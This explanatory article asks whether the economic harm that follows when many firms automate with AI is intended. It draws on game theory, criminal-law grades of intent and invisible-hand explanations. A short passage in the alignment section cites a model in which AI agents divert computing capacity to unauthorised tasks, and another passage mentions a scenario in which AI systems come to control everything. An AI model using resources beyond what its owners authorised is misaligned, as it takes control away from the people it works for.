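# Whether anyone intends the economic harm that many firms cause by adopting AI

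## What it means to ask whether an economic harm was intended

When many companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to cut costs at the same time, their separate decisions can add up to an economic harm that no single company chose, such as lost wages and falling demand. Economists, philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers describe such harm differently. Some see no intention behind it, while others hold that the people who foresaw it share the blame, or that the market has gone wrong in much the same sense that an AI system can. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "intend" means.

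A simple example shows most of the difficulty in asking whether an economic harm was intended. Ten firms of equal size sell to the same customers, many of whom work for one of the firms. AI systems become able to do some of the firms' office work for less than the staff cost, so each firm replaces part of its staff. The people who lose their jobs are slow to find new ones, or find worse-paid ones, and they spend less, so every firm's sales fall. If the lost spending is large enough, all ten firms make less profit than they would have if they had all kept their staff.

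In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this process formally. The firms in their model have perfect foresight, so each knows exactly how layoffs reduce spending, but each still automates too much. The argument assumes that laid-off workers don't quickly find equally good work. If they did, their spending would hold up and there would be no harm to explain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that new kinds of work have largely made up for the jobs lost to automation in the past, and they leave open whether that will continue.

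### Why each firm goes ahead

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on others and that the person or firm making it does not count. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) uses the standard example of pollution. A factory owner weighs the factory's own costs and profits but not the neighbours' medical bills, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to pay those bills too. In the ten-firm case, the harm to others is lost sales. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in wages, but the worker used to buy from all ten firms, so its rivals bear nine tenths of the lost sales. Economists call this a demand externality.

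That definition doesn't refer to anyone's state of mind. The remedy that Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, a tax equal to the harm done to others, is the same whether or not the factory owner knows about the smoke.

A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do. Suppose the nine rivals keep their staff. If the tenth firm automates, it keeps all of the saving and bears only a tenth of the resulting loss in sales. Now suppose the nine rivals automate. Sales have already fallen, and the tenth firm cannot reverse that by keeping its staff. Automating still brings it the same saving and the same tenth of the further loss. As long as the saving on a job is bigger than a tenth of the spending that disappears with it, automating is the better choice in both cases.

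An *equilibrium* is a situation in which nobody could do better by changing course alone. It can still be bad for everyone in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the best-known example. Two suspects each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

If the ten firms agreed to hold back, each would still gain by breaking the agreement, which is why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas deny that better communication would solve the problem. Some other bad equilibria are easy to leave. When all drivers keep left, for example, keeping left is best only because the others do it, so a government that wants everyone on the right can announce a date for the switch.

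### Four things that might have intended it

Asking whether an economic harm was intended requires identifying who or what could have intended it. List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that anything capable of intending must at least have some representation of how things are, some goal for how they should be, and the capacity to act on the two together.

A person passes easily. The chief executive who approves the layoffs has beliefs and reasons, and has probably written some of them down.

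It is less obvious that a firm can have intentions than that a person can, though both law and economics often treat firms as having them. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute wrote and many US states have adapted, defines "person" to include corporations where relevant. Whether a firm can have intentions beyond those of its managers is a question about what philosophers call group agents.

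The market as a whole, meaning the ten firms with their workers and customers, has no board or budget, and there was no meeting where anyone could have planned for its sales to fall. People still say that "the market" wants or punishes things, but only a few of them mean it literally.

An AI program that answers customers' questions probably contains no representation of the sales of ten firms, though one that advises the board on staffing might. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that investigators with access to an algorithm can in principle read its forecasts directly, whereas no court can read a defendant's mind. But Ashton adds that some learning algorithms act well without explicitly predicting the results of their actions, and for those it is hard to say what a finding of foresight would consist of.

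An answer for one of the four does not settle the others, and sometimes no single answer is adequate. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes a businessman, Bob, who can buy an AI system that plans his company's strategy and will make the difference between thriving and struggling. Bob suspects that if everyone does this, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway. People who study AI risk usually sort disasters into misuse (the people involved wanted the bad outcome), misalignment (the AI wanted it and its makers did not) and accident (those in power did not want it, and an error caused it). All three labels could apply to Bob's case. Grace concludes that outcomes depend on how several parties' choices interact and need not reflect any one party's values.

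In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had already argued that sorting harms into misuse and accidents leaves out those that arise from competitive situations, and they listed the displacement of workers as a possible example. In such situations, they wrote, changing one agent's behaviour leaves the risk basically unchanged. The ten firms fit this description well, because if one of them refuses to automate, about nine tenths of the loss in spending still occurs.

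### Grades of intent

Criminal law carefully distinguishes states of mind because courts have to decide how much blame an act deserves. Replacing staff with software is not a crime, so these distinctions are useful here only for comparison. The *Model Penal Code* distinguishes four grades of culpability.

A person acts *purposely* towards a result when causing it is that person's "conscious object". Suppose the richest of the ten firms automates in order to shrink the market until its weaker rivals fail. Its managers may take no pleasure in the slump, but it is their means of eliminating those rivals, and a chosen means counts as intended. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. Someone can also intend an unlikely result. A gunman who tries a nearly hopeless shot and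 hits has intended the killing, and a firm could likewise aim at a slump that it has little power to bring about.

A person acts *knowingly* when aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow. A finance director acts knowingly if he or she believes a forecast of how much spending the firm's layoffs will remove from the sector, and approves them to save on wages. We can distinguish this director from the predatory managers by imagining that the harm doesn't happen. If everyone who lost a job found an equally good one the next morning, the director would be relieved, but the predatory managers' plan would have failed.

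A person acts *recklessly* if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The chief executive does this by reading a warning that layoffs across the sector could drain demand, thinking it may well be right, and ignoring it. A person acts *negligently* if he or she should have been aware of such a risk but was not, like a board that never asks who buys the firm's products. Both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would act, which is hard to judge when all ten firms are doing the same thing.

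The ten-firm case also differs from most courtroom examples because the harm depends on what other firms do. The finance director can be practically certain that the firm's own layoffs will remove some spending, but a slump happens only if the other firms automate too. That is not difficult to predict when automating is a dominant strategy, but the director can know that a slump is coming without knowing that the firm's own conduct will cause it.

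Lawyers and philosophers differ on where "intended" begins on this scale. Under the *Model Penal Code*, "intentionally" means only "purposely". English law is broader. Ashton describes how juries may find intent, even for murder, where the defendant knew that death or serious injury was virtually certain. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who distinguished direct from "oblique" intention, used the term more broadly still. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he imagines Sir Walter Tyrrel out hunting with King William II. Tyrrel aims at a stag, sees that he is as likely to hit the king, shoots, and kills the king. Bentham calls the death obliquely intentional because Tyrrel foresaw that he might kill the king but did not shoot for that reason. A modern American lawyer would more naturally call that recklessness.

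Two people can agree about everything an executive was thinking and still disagree about whether the executive intended the slump. It helps to distinguish *intent*, which is having a result as one's goal or as a chosen means to that goal, from *foresight*, which is expecting a result of one's action without aiming at it.

People have long disagreed about whether that difference matters morally. Under the principle of double effect, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Critics who judge acts by their consequences reject this. Even people who accept the principle have trouble with harms that are closely tied to the plan. A director may claim to have aimed to reduce the wage bill, not anyone's income, but in the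 ten-firm case those are nearly the same event described in two ways. The fall in the whole sector's sales is less closely tied to the director's aim, so it is easier to classify as a side effect.

Intent is also hard to identify in practice. Because automating is profitable whatever a firm's rivals do, a firm that knows about the harm, one that disregards the risk and one that never considered it will all replace nearly the same number of people. An observer who sees only the layoffs cannot tell them apart. The predatory firm might be identifiable if it automates past the point where doing so is profitable. For the others, the evidence has to come from what people wrote or said, or from the information they had when they decided.

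### Alignment with what?

AI researchers also speak of *alignment*, the degree to which a system's behaviour fits a stated target, such as its users' intentions or people's interests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the literature contains many definitions of the term, not all of them compatible. A common one mentions an AI system's goals and values. But scientists still know little about what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so much research uses a simpler definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

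Even the plain formula does not specify what an AI system should be aligned with. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates several targets that people conflate, including instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The customer-service program in the ten-firm case answers questions correctly and cheaply, as its operator told it to, and raises the firm's profit given what the rivals are doing. The same program is aligned if the target is the operator's instructions or the firm's profit, but its use falls far short if the target is the ten firms' joint profit or the incomes of the people it replaced.

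Anyone who claims that an AI system is misaligned first has to state what was intended. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that if nobody fixes the intention independently of the outcome, almost any harm can later pass as "unintended", and "misaligned" comes to mean whatever turned out badly. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system did well by the intentions and knowledge of that year. If Transformers later caused severe harm, a critic who judged only by results would have to call the system misaligned, and it is unclear how many years the critic should wait before judging.

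The argument is convincing within its limits, but it does not restrict the target to what users or developers want. Someone may choose workers' incomes or the public interest as the target, provided they say so beforehand and accept that the system might pass when judged against it.

Naming the target also separates cases that look alike. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents may divert computing capacity from the work intended by firms' owners to an unauthorised task, which raises the risk of a loss that everyone shares. In the ten-firm case, a shared loss follows even though the AI systems do exactly what their owners want.

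### Five views

There are five main views of where the intent or purpose behind such a loss lies, if it lies anywhere:

1. The outcome is nobody's goal: each firm aims at lower costs, and the fall in everyone's sales is a by-product of many separate decisions.
2. People who foresee the harm and go ahead share responsibility for it, even though they do not aim at it.
3. A firm can have intentions of its own, because it has procedures for forming goals and acting on them, and a market cannot, because it has none.
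4. The competitive process itself has a purpose, in the sense that it behaves as though it were maximising some quantity, whether or not anyone in it wants that.
5. Institutions, markets included, can be misaligned without intending anything, when a lasting gap opens between what they produce and the interests they exist to serve.

These five views answer different questions, so someone could consistently believe that nobody aimed at the slump, that the executives who saw it coming are partly to blame, and that the market is failing the people it exists to serve. The sharpest conflict is over whether the market really has a purpose, or whether talk of its purpose is only a convenient way of summarising what ten firms did.

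## How each firm's cost-cutting can produce a loss that no firm wants

In the layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, N firms of equal size sell in one sector, and each has the same number of tasks to do. At first, workers do every task, for a wage w per task. An AI system can do a task at a lower cost c, so a firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. The firms simultaneously choose their automation rates. Each firm's rate α is the share of its tasks that it gives to AI, from 0 to 1.

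Integrating AI into a business also costs money, and the cost rises as a firm moves from easy tasks to harder ones. A firm that has already automated a share α of its tasks pays an integration cost of kα to automate one more, where k sets how steeply the cost rises. If k = 0, integration costs nothing.

Workers are also customers, and they spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products. Someone who loses a job recovers a fraction η of the old wage w, from a new job or from benefits. In the basic version of the model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Automating one task therefore reduces the sector's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. The N firms split sales equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest.

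A firm deciding whether to automate one more task gains s, pays kα for integration and loses ℓ/N in sales. It stops where the gain only just covers the two costs, which is at

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the formula gives more than 1, the firm automates everything, and if it gives less than 0, the firm automates nothing. Now imagine one manager who runs all N firms and wants the largest joint profit. The sales that one firm costs another are now all in the same accounts, so this manager counts the full ℓ against every task and stops earlier, at

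α = (s − ℓ)/k.

This is the *cooperative optimum*. The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where the numerator is the part of the lost spending that rivals would have received.

The firms' perfect foresight does not close this gap. Each firm's formula already includes the damage it does to its own sales, ℓ/N. The formula omits the sales that the firm expects to lose to its rivals' layoffs, because the firm's own choice cannot change them.

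### Ten firms, with numbers

In this example, all amounts are fractions of a wage. AI does a task for 0.7 and integration is free (k = 0), so a firm saves 0.3 on each task it automates. The sector has ten firms, and workers spend half their income there (λ = 0.5). People who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay (η = 0.3), so each automated task reduces workers' income by 0.7 and the sector's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

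A firm that automates a task saves 0.3 and loses 0.035 of its own sales, so it is 0.265 better off. If its nine rivals automate as well, their layoffs cost it 9 × 0.035 = 0.315. The change in the firm's profit, per task, is:

| | Rivals keep their staff | Rivals automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its staff | 0 | −0.315 |
| This firm automates | +0.265 | −0.05 |

Automating leaves a firm better off by 0.265 in both columns. Yet when all ten firms automate, each ends up 0.05 per task worse off than before. Workers lose far more, 0.7 in income for every task they used to do.

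Automation leaves every firm poorer than before only under fairly specific conditions. When integration is free, the saving on a task must be smaller than the spending lost, so in this example AI must cost more than 65% of the wage. Above 96.5%, no firm automates. If the price of AI falls from 70% to 60% of the wage, the saving rises to 40%, and automating everything is best for the ten firms jointly as well as individually. The result is just as sensitive to re-employment. With AI at 70% of the wage, the firms gain as a group once workers who lose their jobs recover more than 40% of their pay.

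A milder result, in which the firms gain from AI but less than they could have, is much easier to produce. If AI costs 0.3 and k = 1, with everything else unchanged, the saving is 0.7, twice the lost spending. Each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, while the joint manager would automate only 35%. Averaged over all its tasks, automated or not, each firm's gain is about 0.012 per task at 66.5%, compared with about 0.061 at 35%. Competition eliminates four fifths of the benefit, and with a very large number of firms it would eliminate all of it.

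Integration costs also make it easier for firms to end up worse off than they started. If AI costs 0.4 in this version, each firm loses about 0.018 per task, although it would have gained 0.031 with restraint.

The cooperative optimum is the best outcome for owners, and its definition does not include workers' welfare. In the milder case, each automated task costs workers 0.7 in income, but the joint manager counts only the 0.35 they would have spent in the sector. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a planner who gives some weight to workers' income. With these numbers, a planner who puts one third of the weight on wages and two thirds on profits would already want no automation.

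### Monopolists and better AI

With a single firm, N = 1, the two formulas are the same. In the first example, a monopolist that automated a task would save 0.3 but lose 0.35 in sales, so it keeps its staff. With one rival of equal size, each firm bears only half of that loss, 0.175, which is well below the saving, so both automate. By the same arithmetic, a firm in an unequal market would hold back only if it made about 86% or more of the sector's sales.

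Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the problem to be worst in industries with many small competitors, not among dominant technology companies. This conclusion applies only to automation, and a monopolist can still overcharge customers and underpay staff in ways that the model leaves out.

Tsoukalas said in a statement carried by HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?* that the pull towards layoffs grows "as AI gets cheaper and more capable". In the model, lower cost and greater capability have different effects. Cheaper AI raises the saving s, which appears in both formulas, so both the firms and the joint manager would automate more. As long as both rates lie between 0 and 1, the gap between them stays the same. When integration is free, cheaper AI can remove the gap, as the drop from 0.7 to 0.6 did.

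More capable AI widens the gap. Suppose AI produces a tenth more per task than a worker does, and each task brings in 1.5 in sales. The first firm to automate has more to sell, and it takes about 0.135 in sales from its rivals for each of the first tasks it automates. That gives every firm an extra reason to automate. But total spending in the sector depends on people's incomes, which the extra output doesn't raise. Once all ten firms have automated, prices have fallen and each firm is back to a tenth of the same total. The joint manager would have ignored the extra sales because they only move from one firm to another.

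Those lower prices benefit anyone who still has money to spend. The model adds up wages and profits but does not account for how much that money buys, so it understates the gain to consumers, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge. They do not claim that more productive AI makes people worse off overall.

### Do laid-off workers stay poor?

The assumption about re-employment matters most. If displaced workers recover their full pay (η = 1), ℓ is zero and the gap closes. If they move to better-paid work, ℓ becomes negative. Each firm's automation then creates customers for its rivals, and because no firm receives the full benefit, firms automate too little. A tax on automation would do harm in that case, and *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) finds large welfare losses from an AI tax set for the wrong case.

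The best-known reason to expect recovery comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their account, technology takes tasks away from workers but also creates new ones, which restore the demand for labour. Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019) reported that the assembly line brought work for line workers, engineers, machinists and financiers, and that such new tasks explain much of that period's productivity growth. But Acemoglu and Restrepo do not think this recovery happens by itself. They argue that recent automation, which they call "so-so automation", has mostly removed jobs without creating many new tasks.

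Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that most economies are in the range where firms automate too much, citing a 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan which found that displaced workers suffer large and lasting losses of earnings. The study is good evidence about displaced workers but weaker evidence about sales, which depend on everyone's income. If automation raises the pay of electricians who wire data centres, their extra spending replaces some of what laid-off office workers no longer spend, and a study that follows only the office workers would not measure that extra spending.

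Firms that get cheaper AI may also expand. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI systems applying for jobs alongside people, with firms choosing how many positions to open. In the simulation, AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when customers respond weakly to lower prices, and almost nothing when they respond strongly. Making AI cheaper relative to people reduces the number of people displaced, because firms grow and hire. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rule out this growth by assuming that workers spend a fixed share of their income in the sector, so a price cut can't draw in spending from elsewhere.

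Finding work may get harder as automation spreads. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the layoff model with two reasons for this. One is congestion, where more people compete for the same openings, so each firm's layoffs slightly worsen the prospects of all displaced workers. The other is that a firm's own automation erodes the skills of the people it later lays off. If firms are identical, their automation rates are the same in both cases. If some firms automate more than others, skill erosion causes a larger total loss than congestion does. Assuming that firms are identical may therefore hide some of the damage.

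Falling wages might also stop the process, since firms have less reason to replace cheaper workers. In the first example, though, the wage would have to fall from 1 to about 0.725, nearly the cost of the AI, before the ten firms no longer wanted to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Pyrrhic resolution, because people would keep their jobs but have much less to spend.

### Where the savings go

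The money that firms save on wages goes to their owners, but the basic model assumes that none of it is spent. Owners do spend less of an extra dollar than workers do. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates that when AI profits raise the value of shares by a dollar, consumption rises by about 1.6 cents. Share ownership in the United States is also concentrated, with the richest 1% holding half of all corporate shares and mutual funds in late 2025 and the poorer half of the population holding 1.1%.

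Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that the gap narrows but remains even if owners spend in the sector. In the milder example, if owners spent half their profits there, the gap would shrink only from 31.5 to 28.6 percentage points. In the first example, owners could not spend enough to make up for the sector's loss, because the firms save 0.3 on each task and the sector loses 0.35.

But people who don't spend their money usually invest it, and investment pays for somebody's work. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas worked out the conditions under which lost wages would shrink the whole economy. In his example, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, and owners spend 20. Prices fall by 30%, but people buy only a little more because they want a limited amount of any product. Output then falls by nearly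 48%, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

Imas doesn't expect this to happen. Owners would have to run out of things they wanted to buy, their savings would have to go uninvested, and governments would have to do nothing about it. In a later conversation with Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said it would be "crazy" for investment to stop in a world with very powerful AI, because there would be data centres and chip factories to build.

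This is a strong objection to the idea that AI layoffs will cause a depression. It is weaker against the milder version of the layoff model, where firms make more money than before but less than they could have. Imas also thinks that people who live on wages could be much worse off even if the economy grows.

The layoff model also leaves out central banks. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, start from the same externality. If the central bank does nothing, the economy falls into a slump with high unemployment. If it keeps interest rates low enough for full employment, the same technology brings an investment boom, and workers eventually consume more than before because output grows enough to outweigh their smaller share of it.

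Fornaro and Wolf describe two limits to this remedy. Real wages have to fall at first to keep everyone employed, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, prices have to rise instead, so the central bank must tolerate inflation. Later, weak spending by workers may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, and the bank cannot easily cut its rate that far. They don't predict which of the two outcomes will happen.

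### One closed sector

Few people spend half their income on the products of any ordinary industry. A law firm that lays off paralegals loses almost nothing when they stop buying legal services. For λ to be as high as 0.5, the "sector" has to be something like the whole consumer economy of a region or country.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their estimate is cautious because they model a single sector, while real layoffs reduce spending in every other sector too. They are right about the total loss. Counting every sector also strengthens their case about incentives, because the number of firms, N, then runs to thousands and each firm bears practically none of the loss it causes. But a model of the whole economy can't reasonably leave out investment, interest rates and prices, as a model of one industry can.

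In a widely read scenario that Citrini Research published in February 2026, layoffs and weak spending feed each other with "no natural brake". The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that there is a brake, because when supply goes up, prices fall and people buy more. His reply addresses the Citrini scenario, not the layoff model.

Albrecht is right that a brake exists, but it may not be strong enough, because its strength depends on how fast prices fall. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) models a country that buys AI services from abroad. In the model, if AI gets cheaper and firms use it only for the same tasks as before, people can buy more and nobody loses work. If firms also give it new tasks, people lose paid hours, and consumption rises or falls depending on how quickly AI use spreads relative to how quickly prices fall.

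The model also covers a single period. Firms that meet year after year can sometimes keep up a tacit agreement, because each fears retaliation if it cheats. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that this would work here. Firms can't easily see how much work their rivals have automated, and a firm that has dismissed its staff and paid for new systems won't readily undo the change.

### When restraint can hold

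*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) challenges the model most directly. It keeps the link between layoffs and lost sales but changes what a firm gains by keeping its staff. Its firms are local service businesses, such as law offices and design studios, and all of them already use AI. Each firm either employs a team of specialists to work with the AI, which costs a fixed amount in salaries, or pays a fee per job to have the AI do most of the work. A firm with a team can charge more and keeps more of each dollar of sales.

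Suppose that a firm with a full team keeps 60 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for AI, and an automated firm keeps 50 cents. The team adds $9 to the payroll. If the firm's sales are $100, the team brings in an extra $10, which is more than its $9 cost, so it is worth keeping. If layoffs elsewhere in town reduce sales to $80, the team brings in only an extra $8, and the firm does better without it.

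So each firm's best choice depends on what the others do, and automating is no longer a dominant strategy. If all the firms keep their teams, local wages support enough sales to pay for those teams. If they all automate, sales are too low for any firm to rebuild its team alone. Both outcomes are stable, but every firm earns more when they all keep their teams. Starting from the same number of surviving teams, firms may rebuild if they expect sales to recover, or automate if they expect sales to shrink.

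In the layoff model, by contrast, the saving on a task is 0.3 whether business is good or bad. Banerjee and Wang treat that as the special case in which lost demand is too weak to change which option is cheaper. Where automating is each firm's best choice whatever other firms do, only permanent pressure will keep them from doing it. Where both situations are stable, temporary support could be enough to restore the teams.

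Local ownership of firms helps in the layoff model because owners spend some of their profits nearby. In Banerjee and Wang's model, it can make the trap more likely, because automated firms send more of their income to an AI supplier outside the region regardless of who owns them. Flexible wages narrow the range of conditions under which both situations are possible, but don't eliminate it.

Different models probably fit different trades. Clients may well pay more for an architect than for an AI design. Customers seem less likely to pay more for a phone company because a person answers the phone. Customer support is one of the industries that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest studying. They propose looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, a combination that is hard to explain if automation simply makes firms more efficient. They also say that displacement is not yet large enough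 for this pattern to show, and that they describe a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

### Other ways to automate too much

Automation can be excessive even if no firm loses a customer. Beraja and Zorzi (2023), in *Inefficient Automation*, look at displaced workers as they search for new work. Moving to another occupation takes years, and people without a wage can't borrow much against future earnings. They have to cut their spending when their income is lowest, so a dollar now is worth far more to them than a dollar in ten years. A firm can borrow, and it discounts future profits at the market interest rate. It therefore automates faster than it would if it preferred money now to money later as strongly as its former workers do.

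Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the best policy would slow automation considerably and raise welfare by 4%. According to Dartmouth's *Study* (2022), a news item from Zorzi's university about an early version of the work, automation should proceed at half its actual speed. The case for slowing automation does not depend on wanting to redistribute income, and much of the welfare gain remains when the government provides generous social insurance.

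The two accounts of excessive automation differ on who would welcome a slowdown. In the layoff model, owners would welcome one because each firm's layoffs reduce other firms' sales. In Beraja and Zorzi's account, the harm falls on workers who are short of cash, and a firm may gain nothing from joint restraint. So only the layoff model describes a loss that none of the firms causing it wants.

Heavy job losses can occur without an externality of either kind. Wang and Wong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, model AI that learns from the workers it assists and then replaces them if renegotiation fails. With US data, the model produces a threefold rise in productivity and a 23% fall in employment, with half of the job losses occurring within five years. But the model also has another possible long-run outcome, in which AI keeps improving and employment grows.

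Critics on the left accept the layoff model's diagnosis but think it doesn't go far enough. The newsletter Unpopular Front describes the model as Marx's idea of coercive competition in the language of conventional economics. It says the model also draws on Keynes, who warned that the wages one business pays are the income of another's customers. In this view, bosses can't choose to stop cutting costs, because a firm that falls behind will fail, and a tax is too weak a response.

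In the model, a firm that keeps its staff while nine rivals automate loses 0.315 per task, but it may still be profitable, and the derivation does not depend on its going bankrupt. The firm automates because doing so leaves it 0.265 better off, and it would make the same choice if its survival were assured.

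## The view that the outcome is nobody's goal

The simplest account of the ten firms' loss is that it has causes but nobody intended it. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson explained social institutions in the same way in 1767. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*, he wrote that nations come by their institutions as "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design." He thought that people try to remove an inconvenience or gain some immediate advantage, and that this leads to results they never imagined. Language is a good example, since millions of speakers shaped English while trying only to make themselves understood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, the economist Hayek thought that social theory has a subject of its own only because such undesigned order exists.

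Adam Smith applied the idea to trade in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He describes a merchant who invests at home because it feels safer than investing abroad, and who puts his money where it will earn most. The merchant thinks only of his own gain, but he also raises the country's output, as though an invisible hand led him to promote "an end which was no part of his intention". Smith claimed only that this was often good for society. Like the merchant, the ten firms produce a result they don't intend, but theirs is bad.

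### Unanticipated and unintended results

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton asked why people who act for a reason so often bring about something they did not expect. Three of the five sources he distinguished could apply to firms adopting AI. People may be ignorant of the consequences, because these depend on too many things for anyone to work out in time. A board can't know how fast several thousand clerks will find new jobs. People may also make an error, often by assuming that whatever worked last time will work again. Managers would do this if they assumed that staff replaced by AI will soon find other work because staff replaced by earlier software did. Finally, people may want the immediate result so badly that they don't look beyond it, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". A chief executive trying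 to make up for a bad quarter is a likely example.

People may also act on *basic values* regardless of the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic. Believers worked hard and spent little because their faith required it, but the wealth they built up eroded their austerity. An executive who believes that a company owes its shareholders the lowest possible costs may never consider the consequences of cutting them. Finally, a *public prediction* can change the behaviour it describes. Marx predicted growing misery for workers, but Merton argued that socialist preaching helped them organise, which slowed this process. A well-publicised warning about AI layoffs might similarly lead a government to prevent them.

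Some of these excuses are better than others. Nobody can blame a board for failing to predict something unpredictable, but a chief executive who didn't try to predict it because the answer might be inconvenient is harder to excuse.

But Merton was explaining why people fail to anticipate a result, and the firms in the layoff model anticipate everything. So anyone who argues that the outcome is nobody's goal has to show that people can fully expect a result without any of them aiming at it.

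### What an invisible-hand explanation has to show

The philosopher Robert Nozick, borrowing from Smith, introduced the term *invisible-hand explanation* in 1974. Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, says that such an explanation shows how a pattern that seems to need a designer can come from agents who have no such pattern in mind. Literature of Liberty's *Invisible Hand Explanations of Society* (1982) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi on the instinct to assume that someone designed any well-ordered arrangement. For example, ten rival firms that all cut a similar share of their staff in the same year can look like a cartel even if they did not coordinate.

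In 1978, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described two mechanisms that these explanations use. In one, many people's separate actions add up to the pattern. In the other, something like natural selection preserves the social patterns that best perform some role. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren 1987) illustrates selection with Hopi rain ceremonies, which may have lasted because they regularly brought a scattered people together. The layoff model uses only the first mechanism, and would work even without selection among firms.

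Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, argues that conservatives who invoke the invisible hand against social planners confuse the two mechanisms. An institution's survival through a long process of selection might be some evidence that it is useful, but the fact that a pattern is the sum of many people's choices is no evidence that the pattern is useful. Nozick likewise calls the notion of an invisible-hand explanation "descriptive, not normative".

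In her 1978 analysis, Ullmann-Margalit also required that the people involved neither foresee nor intend the result, which would disqualify the layoff model if applied strictly. That requirement is too strict because, as Curren points out, traders in a competitive market might foresee the price of beets, and even try to push it there, without having the power to affect it. Their foresight plays no part in explaining the price. Curren would therefore require only that no person or group has all three of foresight, effort and power. Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, first proposes a different revision, in which people may have the outcome in mind as long as it isn't their reason for acting. For example, a doctor may know that a course of action will lead to a patient's death without choosing it for that reason.

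The layoff model passes this test. The only part of the expected slump that a firm considers is its own share of the lost sales, which gives it a reason to keep its staff. In the first numerical example, that reason is too weak to change the firm's decision.

Tieffenbach also argues that people in an invisible-hand process may even aim at the outcome, provided that each sees it as the sum of individual actions and not as something they are doing together. By that definition, ten firms that each hoped for a slump to drive their rivals out of business would still be part of an invisible-hand process. This seems a fair description of how such a slump would arise, but the slump would be the separate goal of ten firms. To show that an outcome was nobody's goal, one therefore has to show both that the firms had no joint plan and that none of them was aiming at it individually.

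### Schelling's street

The best-known worked example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1969 model of racial segregation, which Curren retells with its numbers. Seventy people, 35 white and 35 black, live in a row of seventy houses in random order. Each person's neighbourhood is their own house and the four nearest on each side. People don't mind living among the other group, but they don't want their own group to be a minority in their neighbourhood. Anyone whose group is a minority moves to the nearest place where it isn't.

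After two rounds of moves everyone is satisfied, and the residents have sorted themselves into six solid blocks. The average run of houses of one colour is now nearly twelve houses long, compared with about two in a random row. If the blocks are of similar length, about four fifths of a typical person's neighbours share that person's colour, although nobody asked for more than about half. The residents' preferences could have been met without this sorting. If black and white residents had alternated from house to house, nobody would have been in a minority and nobody would have moved.

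The ten firms' result is also more extreme than any of them would choose for the whole group. In the milder version of the layoff model, a firm that had to pick one automation rate for all ten would pick 35%, but competition takes them to 66.5%. Unlike Schelling's residents, who are content with the outcome, the firms regret it. An alternating street would also have lasted if someone had arranged it, whereas the firms would abandon the 35% rate even if someone got them there.

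Schelling showed that mild preferences could produce segregation, but he didn't show that they actually had. In the comments on Crooked Timber's *Collective Action and Racial Segregation* (2008), the sociologist Kieran Healy notes that Schelling often looked for the simplest mechanism that could in principle generate an outcome. Another commenter adds that people certainly did enforce segregation, sometimes violently, in some times and places. Similarly, the layoff model shows that a slump could happen without anyone planning it, but it can't prove that any actual group of firms didn't plan one.

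### Popper on explaining harm by a plan

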